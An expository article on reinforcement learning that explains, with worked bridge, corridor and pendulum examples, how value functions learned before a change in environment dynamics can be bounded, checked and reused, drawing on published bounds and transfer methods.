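# Reusing a learned value function after the environment changes

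## What a value function stores and how change makes it wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent observes its surroundings, acts on them, and learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Many such agents keep a value function, which is a table or neural network that stores an estimate of the reward still to come from each situation. Learning these estimates takes a lot of experience, all of it from the environment as it was at the time. If a road then closes or a surface ices over, the estimates still describe the environment before the change. The agent can keep using them, correct them, or discard them and learn new ones.

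The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities are the environment's dynamics, and they depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1. The quantity 1/(1−γ), which Chen and colleagues call the effective horizon, is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, about ten at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99.

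A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The state value V(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the agent starts in s and follows π. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the same expected sum when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows π. An agent can act on Q-values without a model of its environment by taking the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value in its current state. With only state values, it would also need P to work out where each action leads.

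Values at neighbouring states constrain each other. For the best possible policy, the constraint is the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, assuming the agent chooses the best action from then on.

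An agent that does not have P can still approach the solution by trial and error. Q-learning, the classic method, adjusts one entry after each step. When action a in state s has produced reward r and next state s′, the update that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where β is a step size between 0 and 1. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, and β sets how much of that gap the update closes. Note that the fresh estimate contains another stored Q-value, the one at s′. If that value is wrong, the correction is wrong too.

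In a table with one entry per state and action, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size β shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof also assumes that the environment is *stationary*, meaning that neither the transition function nor the reward function changes over time. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists this among the key assumptions of the MDP. If the environment does change, β may already be so small that new experience hardly alters the old values.

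### A bridge and a road

For example, suppose an agent in state S has two actions, Bridge and Road. Bridge takes it to the goal with probability p and otherwise leaves it at S. Road always leads to an intermediate state R, where the only action always leads to the goal. These moves earn no reward. At the goal, the agent collects 10 on its next step and the episode ends, so the goal state has value 10. The discount factor is 0.9, and p = 1 throughout learning.

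The old values follow from the Bellman equation, working backwards from the goal:

- Q(Bridge) = 0.9 × 10 = 9
- V(R) = 0.9 × 10 = 9
- Q(Road) = 0.9 × V(R) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

(Some textbook examples, Murphy's grid world among them, pay the reward on entering the goal and not one step later. That convention would give 10 and 9, with the same ranking and the same ratio.)

Now let the bridge decay until p = 0.2, while every reward stays as it was. The Bellman equation for Bridge becomes

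Q(Bridge) = 0.9 × [ 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × V(S) ]

and V(S) depends on what the agent does after a failed crossing. If it tries the bridge again and again until it gets across, Q(Bridge) comes to 6.43. If it gives up after one failure and takes the road, Q(Bridge) is 7.63. Road is still worth 8.1, so Road is now the better choice either way. The stale values, meaning those learned under the earlier dynamics and not yet updated, still stand at 9 and 8.1. An agent that acts greedily on them keeps choosing Bridge and can expect 6.43 where 8.1 was available, about a fifth less.

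A Q-value combines the rewards, the dynamics and the policy that the agent will follow later. A change in any of them can make the Q-value wrong, and the Q-value alone doesn't show which one changed. The successor representation separates out the rewards. *Successor Feature Landmarks for Long-Horizon Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as the expected discounted number of visits to each future state, given a starting state, a first action and a policy. It depends on the policy and the dynamics, but not on the rewards. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value. In the example, the old discounted visits to the goal are 0.9 by Bridge and 0.81 by Road. If the goal's reward doubled to 20, these visits would remain correct, and multiplying them by 20 would give the new Q-values, 18 and 16.2. If p falls to 0.2, the 0.9 is wrong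 because the dynamics have changed.

An agent with an ordinary Q-function must learn a new one even when only the rewards change. *Learning Successor Features with Distributed Hebbian Temporal Memory* (2023) gives this drawback as a reason for separating rewards from dynamics. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which extends the idea to large and continuous state spaces, notes that an agent with a separated representation needs to relearn only the part that changed. This saves substantial learning when the rewards change, but it helps less when the dynamics change, because the agent must then relearn the part that took long experience to build.

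### Kinds of change

Environments can change in quite different ways, and a method that copes with one kind of change may fail on another. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt by using their recent history instead of retraining, classifies changes by what is different, how the change unfolds over time and how visible it is to the agent. This classification is also useful for stored values.

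In the bridge example, the dynamics change but the rewards stay fixed. In practice, both often change together. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019) uses traffic signals as an example. Cars arrive at different rates in peak and off-peak hours, so some patterns of queues become more likely than others. The paper's formal model lets both the transition probabilities P and the reward function r switch.

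Padakandla and colleagues model abrupt change, in which the dynamics stay fixed until a moment unknown to the agent, then switch to another set that stays fixed until the next change. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models drift, which is change that continues over time. A hidden parameter follows, for instance, a noisy sine wave and shifts the transition probabilities, while the reward function stays fixed. After an abrupt change, the agent has a fixed set of correct values to learn. Under drift, the correct values keep changing, so the agent's estimates lag slightly behind them. When the drift is cyclical, as with a sine wave, values that were wrong for a while can become right again. This is a reason not to delete them, though it doesn't apply to one-way change.

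Changes also differ in extent. The decayed bridge is a local change, since only one action in one state behaves differently. A global change alters the dynamics nearly everywhere. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (Pettet, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. At first the agent always goes where it intends. Then every cell becomes more slippery, and the agent goes the intended way with probability 1/3 and slides to either side with probability 1/3 each. Even a local change in dynamics can make the values of other states wrong. Any state from which the best route ran over the bridge now has a wrong value, with the error discounted by the state's distance from the bridge. States beyond the bridge keep their correct values. For example,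 V(R) is 9 before and after the change because no path from R crosses the bridge.

The last distinction is whether the agent has a correct model of the new dynamics. Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Gym*, a toolkit of simulated environments that change while the agent acts, distinguish noticing a change from knowing the new parameters. A monitor may detect a change without being able to supply the new P. In the example, the agent may get no warning, or learn that the bridge is worse, or learn that p is exactly 0.2. Keplinger and colleagues tabulate eleven earlier formulations of the problem. The agent is notified of a change in six of them, and in only two of those six does it also have the changed parameters. Even then, it has only the current parameters, not a forecast of how they will keep changing. Results that assume a known new model therefore cover a small, favourable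 part of the field, but the assumption can be realistic, since a traffic authority may well know which roads are blocked.

### Why not simply recompute

Anyone who knows p can solve the bridge problem by calculation. The standard method for a known model is value iteration, which repeatedly sweeps through every state and action, applying the Bellman equation to each. Chen and colleagues prove that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so cutting the error to a hundredth takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. The obstacle is usually the size of each sweep rather than the number of sweeps. When a state combines many variables, such as the position of every ambulance in a city, each added variable multiplies the number of states, and Murphy notes that solving the problem exactly then becomes intractable.

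Without a model, the agent has to learn from many samples. Chen and colleagues show that Q-learning can get every value within ε of the truth with high probability using on the order of SA / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also show that the number of samples Q-learning needs does grow with the fourth power of 1/(1−γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that factor by ten thousand. These results assume a simulator that supplies a transition from any state on request, whereas a robot or a dispatch service has to reach a state before it can learn anything there.

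Pettet and colleagues study the interval between detecting a change in the environment and having a new, nearly optimal policy ready. They give the example of a city that stations its ambulances in anticipation of accidents, using a policy learned for normal traffic. Unexpected congestion changes how long every journey takes, and so changes the transition function. First responders cannot wait for a new policy to finish training, and a poor one delays them in an emergency. Planning afresh for each decision avoids retraining, but when a call has already come in, every second of computation adds to the response time.

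### Three uses of stale values

The simplest thing an agent can do during that interval is keep taking the greedy action under its old values. This needs no computation and no model, and it does no harm as long as the old best action is still the best. Pettet and colleagues base their work on the hypothesis that good actions mostly remain good after a small change, and they prove a bound on how much the values can change. The hypothesis fails in the bridge example with p = 0.2, where the agent keeps walking onto a bad bridge.

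An agent with a current model can use the old values in planning. It simulates a few steps with the new dynamics, then uses the old values to estimate the return from there. Looking one step ahead from S with the correct p and the old V(S) = 9 gives Bridge a value of 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9) = 8.28. This is much closer to the true value than 9, but it is still above Road's 8.1, so the agent still chooses wrongly. Looking two steps ahead gives 7.76, and the agent takes the road. Each further step multiplies the old value's influence by γ and, in this example, also by the probability of a failed crossing. Pettet and colleagues instead average old Q-values with the results of a tree search.

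The remaining use is as a starting point for further learning. The agent keeps its old table and corrects the entries as it gains new experience. This requires no model, but the correction can be slow. Suppose the agent acts greedily and the step size β is 0.1. After a failed crossing it is back at S, where the highest stored value is still Bridge's 9, so the new estimate is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the update lowers Q(Bridge) only from 9 to 8.91. Bridge drops below Road only after eleven failures in a row, and a successful crossing in between pushes its value back up towards 9. An agent that started from zero everywhere would not begin by overvaluing Bridge, but it would also have to find the road again.

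Plain Q-learning makes this last use by default. Padakandla and colleagues point out that the algorithm has no mechanism for detecting a change, so it keeps updating the same Q-values, and the policy learned for the old environment is lost as those values come to fit the new one. If the traffic later returns to its earlier pattern, the agent has to learn it again.

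## How far values can move and when the old best action stays best

One way to check whether the old best actions are still best is to bound how far any Q-value can have moved. Pettet and colleagues express this bound using the transition change η. For each state and action, they add up the absolute changes in all the next-state probabilities, and η is the largest such total. When the bridge's success probability falls from 1 to 0.5, the probability of moving to the goal falls by 0.5 and the probability of moving to S rises by 0.5, so η = 1. On Frozen Lake, the change to slippery ice gives η = 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. The largest possible η is 2.

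Suppose that no reward exceeds R in size and that the rewards themselves stay the same. Pettet and colleagues prove that no optimal Q-value then moves by more than

ε = γηR / (1−γ)²

### Where the two factors of 1/(1−γ) come from

The proof compares the old and new environments over a growing number of steps. Let κₙ be the largest difference between old and new optimal state values if everything stops after n steps. With one step, only the immediate reward counts, and that hasn't changed, so κ₁ = 0. With n steps, the Bellman equation makes the difference between the new and old Q-value of an action equal to γ times

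Σ P_new V_new − Σ P_old V_old = Σ P_new (V_new − V_old) + Σ (P_new − P_old) V_old

where the values on the right are those for n−1 steps. The first sum on the right is an average of value differences one step later, so it is at most κₙ₋₁. The second sum weights the old values by the changes in probability. Those changes add up to at most η in size, and no state can be worth more than R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ), so the second sum is at most ηR/(1−γ). Choosing the best action in each state doesn't enlarge the difference, because if two lists of numbers differ by at most x in every entry, their maxima also differ by at most x. This gives

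κₙ ≤ γ [ ηR/(1−γ) + κₙ₋₁ ]

Applying the inequality again and again produces γηR/(1−γ) multiplied by 1 + γ + γ² + …, and that series sums to 1/(1−γ). So one factor of 1/(1−γ) is there because a single misdirected step can cost the agent a whole future of rewards, and the other is there because the misdirection can recur at every step. (Readers who check the published proof should know that several of its lines have ε where η is meant.)

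In the bridge example R = 10 and γ = 0.9, so at p = 0.5 the bound is 0.9 × 1 × 10 / 0.01 = 900. An agent that keeps trying the bridge has Q(Bridge) = 0.9 × [0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × Q(Bridge)], which solves to 4.5/0.55, or about 8.18. The value has fallen by only 0.82, and Bridge is still the better choice because Road is still worth 8.1. The bound adds no information here, since non-negative rewards of at most 10 already keep every value between 0 and 100. Pettet and colleagues call the bound "admittedly loose".

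Part of the slack lies in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, examine the standard result of this kind, which compares one fixed policy in two environments. They point out that the step-by-step recursion lets the change misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, and after enough steps the total misplaced is more than the whole. They track the overlap instead. After t steps, at least (1−η/2)ᵗ of the probability is still where it would have been without the change. For rewards between 0 and R, this limits the change in a policy's value to

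R/(1−γ) − R/(1−γ(1−η/2))

Since the limit holds for every policy, it also holds for the optimal state values. At p = 0.5 the limit is 81.8, which is much lower than 900 but still a hundred times the true change.

No general formula in η, γ and R can give a tighter limit, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches theirs exactly. It has two states, and the agent stays forever in the one it starts in. It gets a reward at every step in the first state and none in the second. After the change, the agent moves from the first to the second with probability η/2 per step and can't return. Their formula also shows that the worst case does grow with the square of 1/(1−γ) when the change is small. If the bridge's success rate falls only to 0.9995, then η = 0.001 and the exact worst case is 0.448. The limit from Pettet and colleagues, which also allows for negative rewards, is 0.9.

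The rest of the slack comes from the environment, because a failed crossing leaves the agent at S. S is worth 9 under the old values, almost as much as the goal's 10, so the second sum in the proof is only 0.5 × (9 − 10) = −0.5, whereas the general argument has to allow for 100. A robot that falls over and can't get up is much closer to the worst case than the bridge example is.

### The action-gap condition

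Knowing how far values can move is useful because the greedy choice depends only on their order. Let a be the best action in some state under the old values, let b be any other action there, and let ψ be the old action gap, the lead of the best action over the second best. If no Q-value has moved by more than ε, then a is now worth at least Q_old(a) − ε, and b is worth at most Q_old(b) + ε. Subtracting gives

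Q_new(a) − Q_new(b) ≥ ψ − 2ε

So if ψ is larger than 2ε, the old greedy action is still best, and the new gap is at least ψ − 2ε. If this holds in every state, the old policy is still optimal.

Pettet and colleagues prove that the new gap is at most ψ + 2ε, and they use this upper limit in a guarantee for their method of averaging stale Q-values with search results. The guarantee should use the lower limit, ψ − 2ε, because it has to hold for the smallest gap that may remain. With all the weight on the stale values, their formula would guarantee that the old best action stays best after any change, and the bridge at p = 0.2 is a counterexample.

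The old gap at S is 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, so the condition requires ε below 0.45. How much decay this permits depends on how the agent obtains ε. The general bound is 900η here, which stays below 0.45 only while p is above 0.99975. The exact ε would permit far more decay, but Singh and Yee (1994) note in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that computing it in practice requires already having the optimal values. They recommend instead that the agent make one sweep of value iteration with the present dynamics and record the largest adjustment δ. The error ε is then at most δ/(1−γ). At p = 0.5 the sweep lowers Q(Bridge) from 9 to 8.55, so δ = 0.45 and ε is at most 4.5. This method needs a current model, but it takes one sweep rather than the dozens that a full solution would.

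| What the agent uses | Bridge guaranteed best when p is above |
| --- | --- |
| η and R only | 0.99975 |
| One Bellman sweep with the new dynamics | 0.95 |
| The exact value error ε | 0.655 |
| The new optimal Q-values themselves | 0.474 |

The last row is where the best action changes from Bridge to Road. Setting the value of repeated crossing, 9p / (0.1 + 0.9p), equal to Road's 8.1 gives p = 0.474. Between 0.474 and 0.655, Bridge is still best, but the action-gap condition doesn't guarantee it, even if ε is known exactly. At p = 0.5, for instance, twice the error is 1.64, which exceeds the gap of 0.9. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Its factor of 2 allows for the best action's value falling by ε while its rival's rises by ε. Road's value doesn't change in this example, so Bridge's value can fall by the entire gap before the order reverses.

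When the condition fails, the old values may still rule out some actions. By the same argument, the new best action must have an old value within 2ε of the old maximum, so the agent can ignore any action whose old value is lower than that. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) proves a version of this that keeps at least one nearly optimal action in each state. Suppose S had a third action, with an old value of 5. At p = 0.2, the optimal Q(Bridge) is 7.63, so the error is 1.37 and the cut-off is 9 − 2.74 = 6.26. The agent can ignore the third action and only has to find out whether Bridge or Road is better.

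### What a wrong choice costs

At p = 0.2 the greedy action is wrong, and always choosing Bridge loses 8.1 − 6.43 = 1.67. The classical bound on such losses is

loss ≤ 2ε / (1−γ)

for an agent that acts greedily on Q-values that are wrong by at most ε. The proof by Singh and Yee is short. If the agent picks b when a is best, then b's stored value was at least as high as a's. Each of them is off by at most ε, so b is truly worse by at most 2ε. The agent loses that much now, and in the next state it can lose at most the maximum loss again, discounted by γ. A maximum loss L therefore satisfies L ≤ 2ε + γL, which rearranges to the bound.

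The bridge example shows exactly how this loss accumulates. Attempting the bridge once and acting optimally afterwards has a value of 7.63, so the first mistake loses 8.1 − 7.63 = 0.47. With probability 0.8 the agent is back at S and repeats the mistake, discounted by 0.9. The total loss, 0.47 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …), adds up to 1.67. This is about 3.6 times the first loss, below the factor of 10 in the bound, because a successful crossing ends the sequence. With ε = 1.37, the bound is 27.4.

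An agent that has only state values can still look one step ahead if it knows the current dynamics and rewards. Singh and Yee's bound then becomes 2γε/(1−γ), where ε is now the error in the state values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates and proves this version. It calculates that a 1% error in the values can produce up to a 198% error in the policy's value, which corresponds to γ = 0.99, and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite". The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* also say the bound is quite likely loose.

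If learning had finished before the change, stale values are the correct values of the old environment, and acting greedily on them reproduces the policy that was optimal there. Lobel and Parr show that running such a policy in the changed environment loses at most twice the fixed-policy limit. The limit counts twice because the new optimal policy can lose at most that much when moved into the old environment, where the old policy is at least as good, and the old policy can lose at most that much when moved into the new one. Substituting Pettet and colleagues' ε into the loss bound gives a looser bound, 2γηR/(1−γ)³, with the horizon cubed. For the bridge at p = 0.9995, this combined bound allows a loss of 18, while the direct one allows 0.9.

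Typical losses should be smaller still, because errors tend to reverse choices where the actions' values are close. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand studies problems with two actions. Value errors of at most ε can reverse the choice only in states where the gap between the actions' values is at most 2ε, so the wrong action is worse by no more than 2ε. The total loss then depends on how often the optimal policy visits states with small gaps. Farahmand assumes that the share of visits that go to states with a non-zero gap below t shrinks at least as fast as some power tᶻ. The bound on the loss then shrinks like ε¹⁺ᶻ, so with z = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. In a test on a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, the value error after k sweeps of value iteration fell roughly as γᵏ, while the loss fell as γ to the power 1.85k. The theorem holds for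 any estimate of the optimal Q-values, including stale ones, but its bound depends on the gaps in the new environment, and an agent with stale values only has the old gaps.

A policy can also lose little discounted reward and still fail at its task. In an example from Singh and Yee, the task's only aim is to reach a goal. With heavy discounting, a policy that never arrives can have almost the same value as one that goes straight there. For example, at γ = 0.9, a goal worth 10 that lies 60 steps away has a present value of 0.018. An agent that wanders forever loses no more than that, so it would be nearly optimal under any bound on discounted loss.

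### Weighting each change by the values it affects

The bounds so far summarise the whole change in one number, η, taken from the state and action where the dynamics changed most. This is wasteful when the change is local, or when it affects only states that are worth little. Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, replace η by a separate measure for each state and action:

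D(s, a) = |r_new − r_old| + γ Σ V(s′) |P_new(s′ | s, a) − P_old(s′ | s, a)|

Each change in probability counts in proportion to the value of the state whose probability it alters. The measure also includes changes in reward. To get from D to a limit on the Q-values, the agent has to add up the differences it may meet later, and these follow an equation with the same form as the Bellman equation:

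d(s, a) = D(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max d(s′, a′)

The optimal Q-value of action a in state s changes by at most d(s, a). One can calculate d using V from the old environment and P from the new one, or the reverse. Both choices give valid bounds, so the smaller one applies.

For Bridge at p = 0.5, taking V from the old environment gives D = 0.9 × 0.5 × (10 + 9) = 8.55 and d = 15.5. Taking V from the new environment instead gives d = 8.18. Even the smaller limit is ten times the true change, because the formula adds the values of the goal and S, while the effect of moving probability from one to the other depends on the difference between their values, which is only 1. For Road, d is exactly zero, since neither Road nor anything after it has changed, whereas the general bound would allow Road's value to change by 900, as it does for Bridge.

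Lecarpentier and colleagues use d to compute an upper bound on the Q-values of a new task. They build on RMax, an exploration algorithm that assigns every action it has tried too rarely the highest value possible, which is 1/(1−γ) when rewards are at most 1. Acting greedily on these optimistic values leads the agent towards what it doesn't know yet. Any upper bound on the true value would work, and a lower one reduces the exploration needed. Their version, Lipschitz RMax (LRMax), uses the old Q-value plus d(s, a). If it has several earlier tasks in memory, it takes the lowest of the resulting bounds, capped at 1/(1−γ).

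The difficulty is that d depends on both environments, and the agent has only partly explored the new one, and perhaps the old one too. LRMax handles this separately for each state and action:

- If it has enough samples from both environments, it compares the two learned models and adds a margin for sampling error.
- If it has enough from only one, it assumes the most different model possible for the other.
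- If it has too few from either, it uses the largest difference that any two models could have.

It then solves the equation for d with these cautious figures, and solves it again each time it has collected enough samples of another action. As the agent explores, the estimates of D shrink and the ceilings come down. Early on, the ceilings may be useless, because without further knowledge D can be as large as (1+γ)/(1−γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9, and the ceiling is then no lower than RMax's. The designer can help by supplying an upper bound, D_max, on D between any two tasks in the series. If D_max is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, d starts at no more than 0.1/(1−0.9) = 1, and an old Q-value of 3 gives a ceiling of 4, where RMax would have 10. With D_max = 1, the bound on d is already 10, so the old values don't lower the ceiling until the agent has explored.

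Using old values to set a ceiling on the new ones is more careful than copying the old values into the new table. Lecarpentier and colleagues illustrate the danger of copying with a corridor that ends in a junction, where the reward moves from one branch to the other. An earlier method, which matches states by how similarly they behave, would copy the old values along the whole corridor. A Q-learning agent would then keep walking to the wrong branch for a time that grows with the corridor's length and can be arbitrarily long. Researchers call this negative transfer, meaning that reuse leaves the agent worse off than starting afresh. A ceiling that is too high only leads to exploration that RMax would have done anyway, so LRMax's worst-case guarantee is no worse than RMax's.

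The main experiment used an 11 × 11 grid with three rewarding cells in one corner. The five possible tasks differed in their rewards (0.8 to 1) and in the probability that the agent slips (0 to 0.1). Each run drew 15 tasks in sequence and gave the agent 2,000 ten-step episodes on each. LRMax benefited from earlier experience starting with the second task. A rival method, MaxQInit, uses the highest Q-value seen across earlier tasks as its ceiling. This is safe only after it has sampled enough tasks, so it could not use this ceiling until task 12. By then the ceiling was tight enough that MaxQInit hardly needed to explore. Taking the lower of the two methods' ceilings worked best, and a smaller D_max made learning faster.

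In LRMax's learning curves, returns were high in the first episodes because the ceilings were highest where earlier tasks had given high rewards, and the agent went there directly. Returns then dropped because, as the agent learned the true values of these regions, their ceilings fell below those of unexplored places, and it explored those instead. It settled on the optimal policy only after ruling them out. This temporary drop follows from using old values as ceilings, and it is a drawback for an agent that has to perform well during the change.

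The main experiment varied both rewards and slipping, so it doesn't isolate a change in dynamics. A smaller experiment comes closer, using a maze that switched at random between two arrangements of walls. A version of LRMax that estimated from experience the maximum difference between tasks did best, and MaxQInit performed similarly, but this was a single run of 30 tasks.

Lecarpentier and colleagues saw no negative transfer in any experiment. I would be​ wrong to credit this entirely to the theorem, however.

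## When the ranking of states survives although the numbers do not

A bound that depends only on η includes a possible loss for every shift in probability, even if another action makes up for it. Consider a corridor of five cells with the goal in cell 5. The Right button moves the agent one cell towards the goal, and the Left button moves it one cell away. In cell 1, a wall blocks Left and the agent stays in place. As in the bridge example, moves give no reward, the goal has value 10 and γ is 0.9.

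| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (goal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10 |
| Q(Right) | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | – |
| Q(Left) | 5.90 | 5.90 | 6.56 | 7.29 | – |

Now suppose someone swaps what the two buttons do. In cell 3, Right used to always lead to cell 4 and now always leads to cell 2. Two probabilities have changed by 1 each, so η = 2, the largest possible value. The bound from Pettet and colleagues allows Q-values to change by up to 1,800, and the one from Lobel and Parr allows optimal state values to change by up to 90. In fact, the optimal state values don't change, because the agent can still reach the same neighbouring cells in one step.

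The old Q-values now rank the wrong button higher in every cell. An agent that acts greedily on them walks to cell 1 and pushes against the wall forever. In cell 4, the true value of Right falls from 9 to 7.29 while that of Left rises from 7.29 to 9. Both change by 1.71, which is also the old action gap, so the new gap is exactly ψ − 2ε. The bridge example did not need the full factor of 2 in the action-gap condition, but this one does.

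An agent that keeps only the old V but knows where each action now leads does much better. In cell 3, it calculates that Left leads to cell 4, worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and Right leads to cell 2, worth 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56. It correctly presses Left, and one step of lookahead also finds the correct action in every other cell.

V(s) is a maximum over actions, so it depends on which moves are available, not on which button produces each move, as long as the rewards are attached to the moves. Q(s, a) is the value of pressing a particular button, so it can change when the buttons are rewired. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) makes the same point about Q-values trained in a simulator, which real transitions can make wrong even for familiar states and actions. The rewiring preserves only the value of acting optimally. The old policy of always pressing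 Right, for example, is now worth nothing in cells 1 to 4.

Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Q(s,s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients*, tested this on an 11 × 11 grid. Their agent stores a value for each pair of neighbouring states and separately records which action leads from one to the other. After training, they shuffled the labels of the four movement actions. The pair values stayed correct, so the agent only had to relearn the record of actions, which it did much faster than a Q-learning agent could correct its old Q-table. The Q-learning agent also recovered fairly quickly. They think this was probably because its old values were closer to the correct ones than uniform initial values would have been. Their agent kept its advantage when they added an action that returned the agent to the start, which made a wrong choice of action more harmful.

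The method of Edwards and colleagues needs deterministic dynamics, because a pair value assumes that the agent can reliably reach the neighbour it chooses. On a windy cliff path with a 50% chance of falling off, their agent ignored the risk and did badly. Lookahead with V and the full transition function accounts for such risks by averaging over possible next states.

### Improvable value functions

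In the corridor the old V is still exactly right, which is a lot to ask of a changed environment. A weaker condition is often enough. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call a value function improvable if, for every state s,

max [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P_new(s′ | s, a) V_old(s′) ] ≥ V_old(s)

where the maximum runs over actions a. In words, the agent always has some action whose immediate reward plus discounted stale value is at least the stale value of the state it is in. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, apply this condition to values that a robot learned in a simulator, with reality as the new environment.

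An agent that always takes the maximising action then earns at least V_old(s) from every state. This is because V_old(s) is at most one reward plus γ times the stale value of the next state, and the same bound applies to that state and each one after it. After n steps, the remaining stale value has weight γⁿ, which vanishes as n grows, so V_old(s) is at most the discounted sum of the actual rewards.

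An improvable value function therefore never exceeds the new optimal values. The bridge at p = 0.2 fails this test because the stale V(S) is 9 and the new optimum is 8.1. One step of lookahead shows the failure directly, since the better action has a value of only 8.28, below 9. The slippery version of Frozen Lake fails similarly, because actions no longer reliably move the agent in the intended direction.

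Yin and colleagues use a pendulum to show how the dynamics can change a great deal without breaking the condition. The state consists of the arm's angle s₁ and its angular velocity s₂, and the action a is the torque from a motor. In a time step Δt, the angle changes by s₂Δt in both environments. The velocity changes as follows, where g is gravity and l the length of the arm:

- Simulator: Δt × [ (g/l) sin s₁ + a ]
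- Reality: Δt × [ (g/l) sin s₁ + a + e(s₁, s₂) ]

The extra term e stands for friction or another force that the simulator leaves out. Wherever e isn't zero, the same torque takes the real pendulum to a different state than the simulator predicts, so η is again 2, however weak the force. But the agent can reach exactly the predicted state by applying the simulator policy's torque minus e. If the policy's torque is 1.5 and friction contributes −0.4, the agent applies 1.9. The old V therefore remains improvable, although the old policy may perform badly.

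The example assumes that the motor can supply any torque. If its limit were 1.7, the agent could not reach the old next state and the condition could fail. The example also assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If the reward also penalized the energy used to produce torque, the same motion would now receive less reward, and the old V could be too high.

The condition holds if every state still has an action that gives the same reward and the same distribution over next states as the old policy's action did, even if other actions are lost. A closed door can remove the needed action. Suppose the corridor also has a side passage, five moves long, from cell 1 to the goal, and a door closes between cells 3 and 4. In cell 3 the agent can now stay where it is, which one step of lookahead values at 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, or go back to cell 2, for 6.56. Both are below 8.1, so the condition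 fails. It fails only in this cell, but an agent looking one step ahead will walk from cells 1 and 2 to the door and wait there forever. The route through the side passage takes seven moves from cell 3 and is worth 4.78.

If the entrance to the side passage had closed instead, every old value would still be correct, because no optimal route went through it. If a new shortcut had opened, the old V would be too low but still improvable, and the agent would earn at least as much as before.

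It isn't enough for the stale values to be too low everywhere, because each state also needs an action that appears to match its old value. Suppose a state's only good exit closes while another exit starts leading to a region that has just become valuable. The state's true value may go up, but the agent judges the other exit by the region's stale value, which is still low, so no action appears to match the state's old value.

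An improvable value function can rank states badly. Cheng and colleagues show this on a chain of ten cells, where the best policy is always to move right. They guided the agent with one of two value functions. A setting λ, between 0 and 1, determined how much the agent relied on its own experience of long-term reward instead. One function held the values of a policy that moves at random, and the other held those of a short-sighted policy. Both are improvable, as the values of any policy are in the environment where it runs. The random policy earns less from the starting cell than the short-sighted one, but its values follow the same trend along the chain as the optimal values. The agent found the optimal policy at λ = 0.5 with the random policy's values, but needed λ closer to 1 with the short-sighted policy's values.

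Cheng and colleagues also prove that adding the same constant to every state's value does not affect their method. In one-step lookahead, for example, every action's estimate shifts by γ times the constant, so the order of the actions stays the same. In classical planning, too, *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (2023) trained functions to guide search on eight problems, and those trained to order states correctly always did better than those trained to estimate the distance to the goal.

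### Looking several steps ahead

In the bridge example, a second step of lookahead corrected a choice that one step got wrong. In H-step lookahead, an agent with a current model scores each plan by

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴ V_old(s_H)

takes the first action of the best plan, and plans again from wherever it ends up. The stale value appears only in the last term. If it is wrong by at most ε, the score is wrong by at most γᴴε.

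With H steps of lookahead, waiting at the closed door scores 0.9ᴴ × 8.1, which shrinks as H grows. Walking back towards the side passage scores 4.78 from H = 3 onwards. At four steps, waiting still scores higher, at 5.31. The two plans tie at five steps, and at six the agent leaves the door. So lookahead can repair a broken ranking, but only if it is long enough to discount the old value at the door below the score for walking back.

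*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) gives a bound on the resulting loss when the model is exact:

loss ≤ 2γᴴε / (1−γᴴ)

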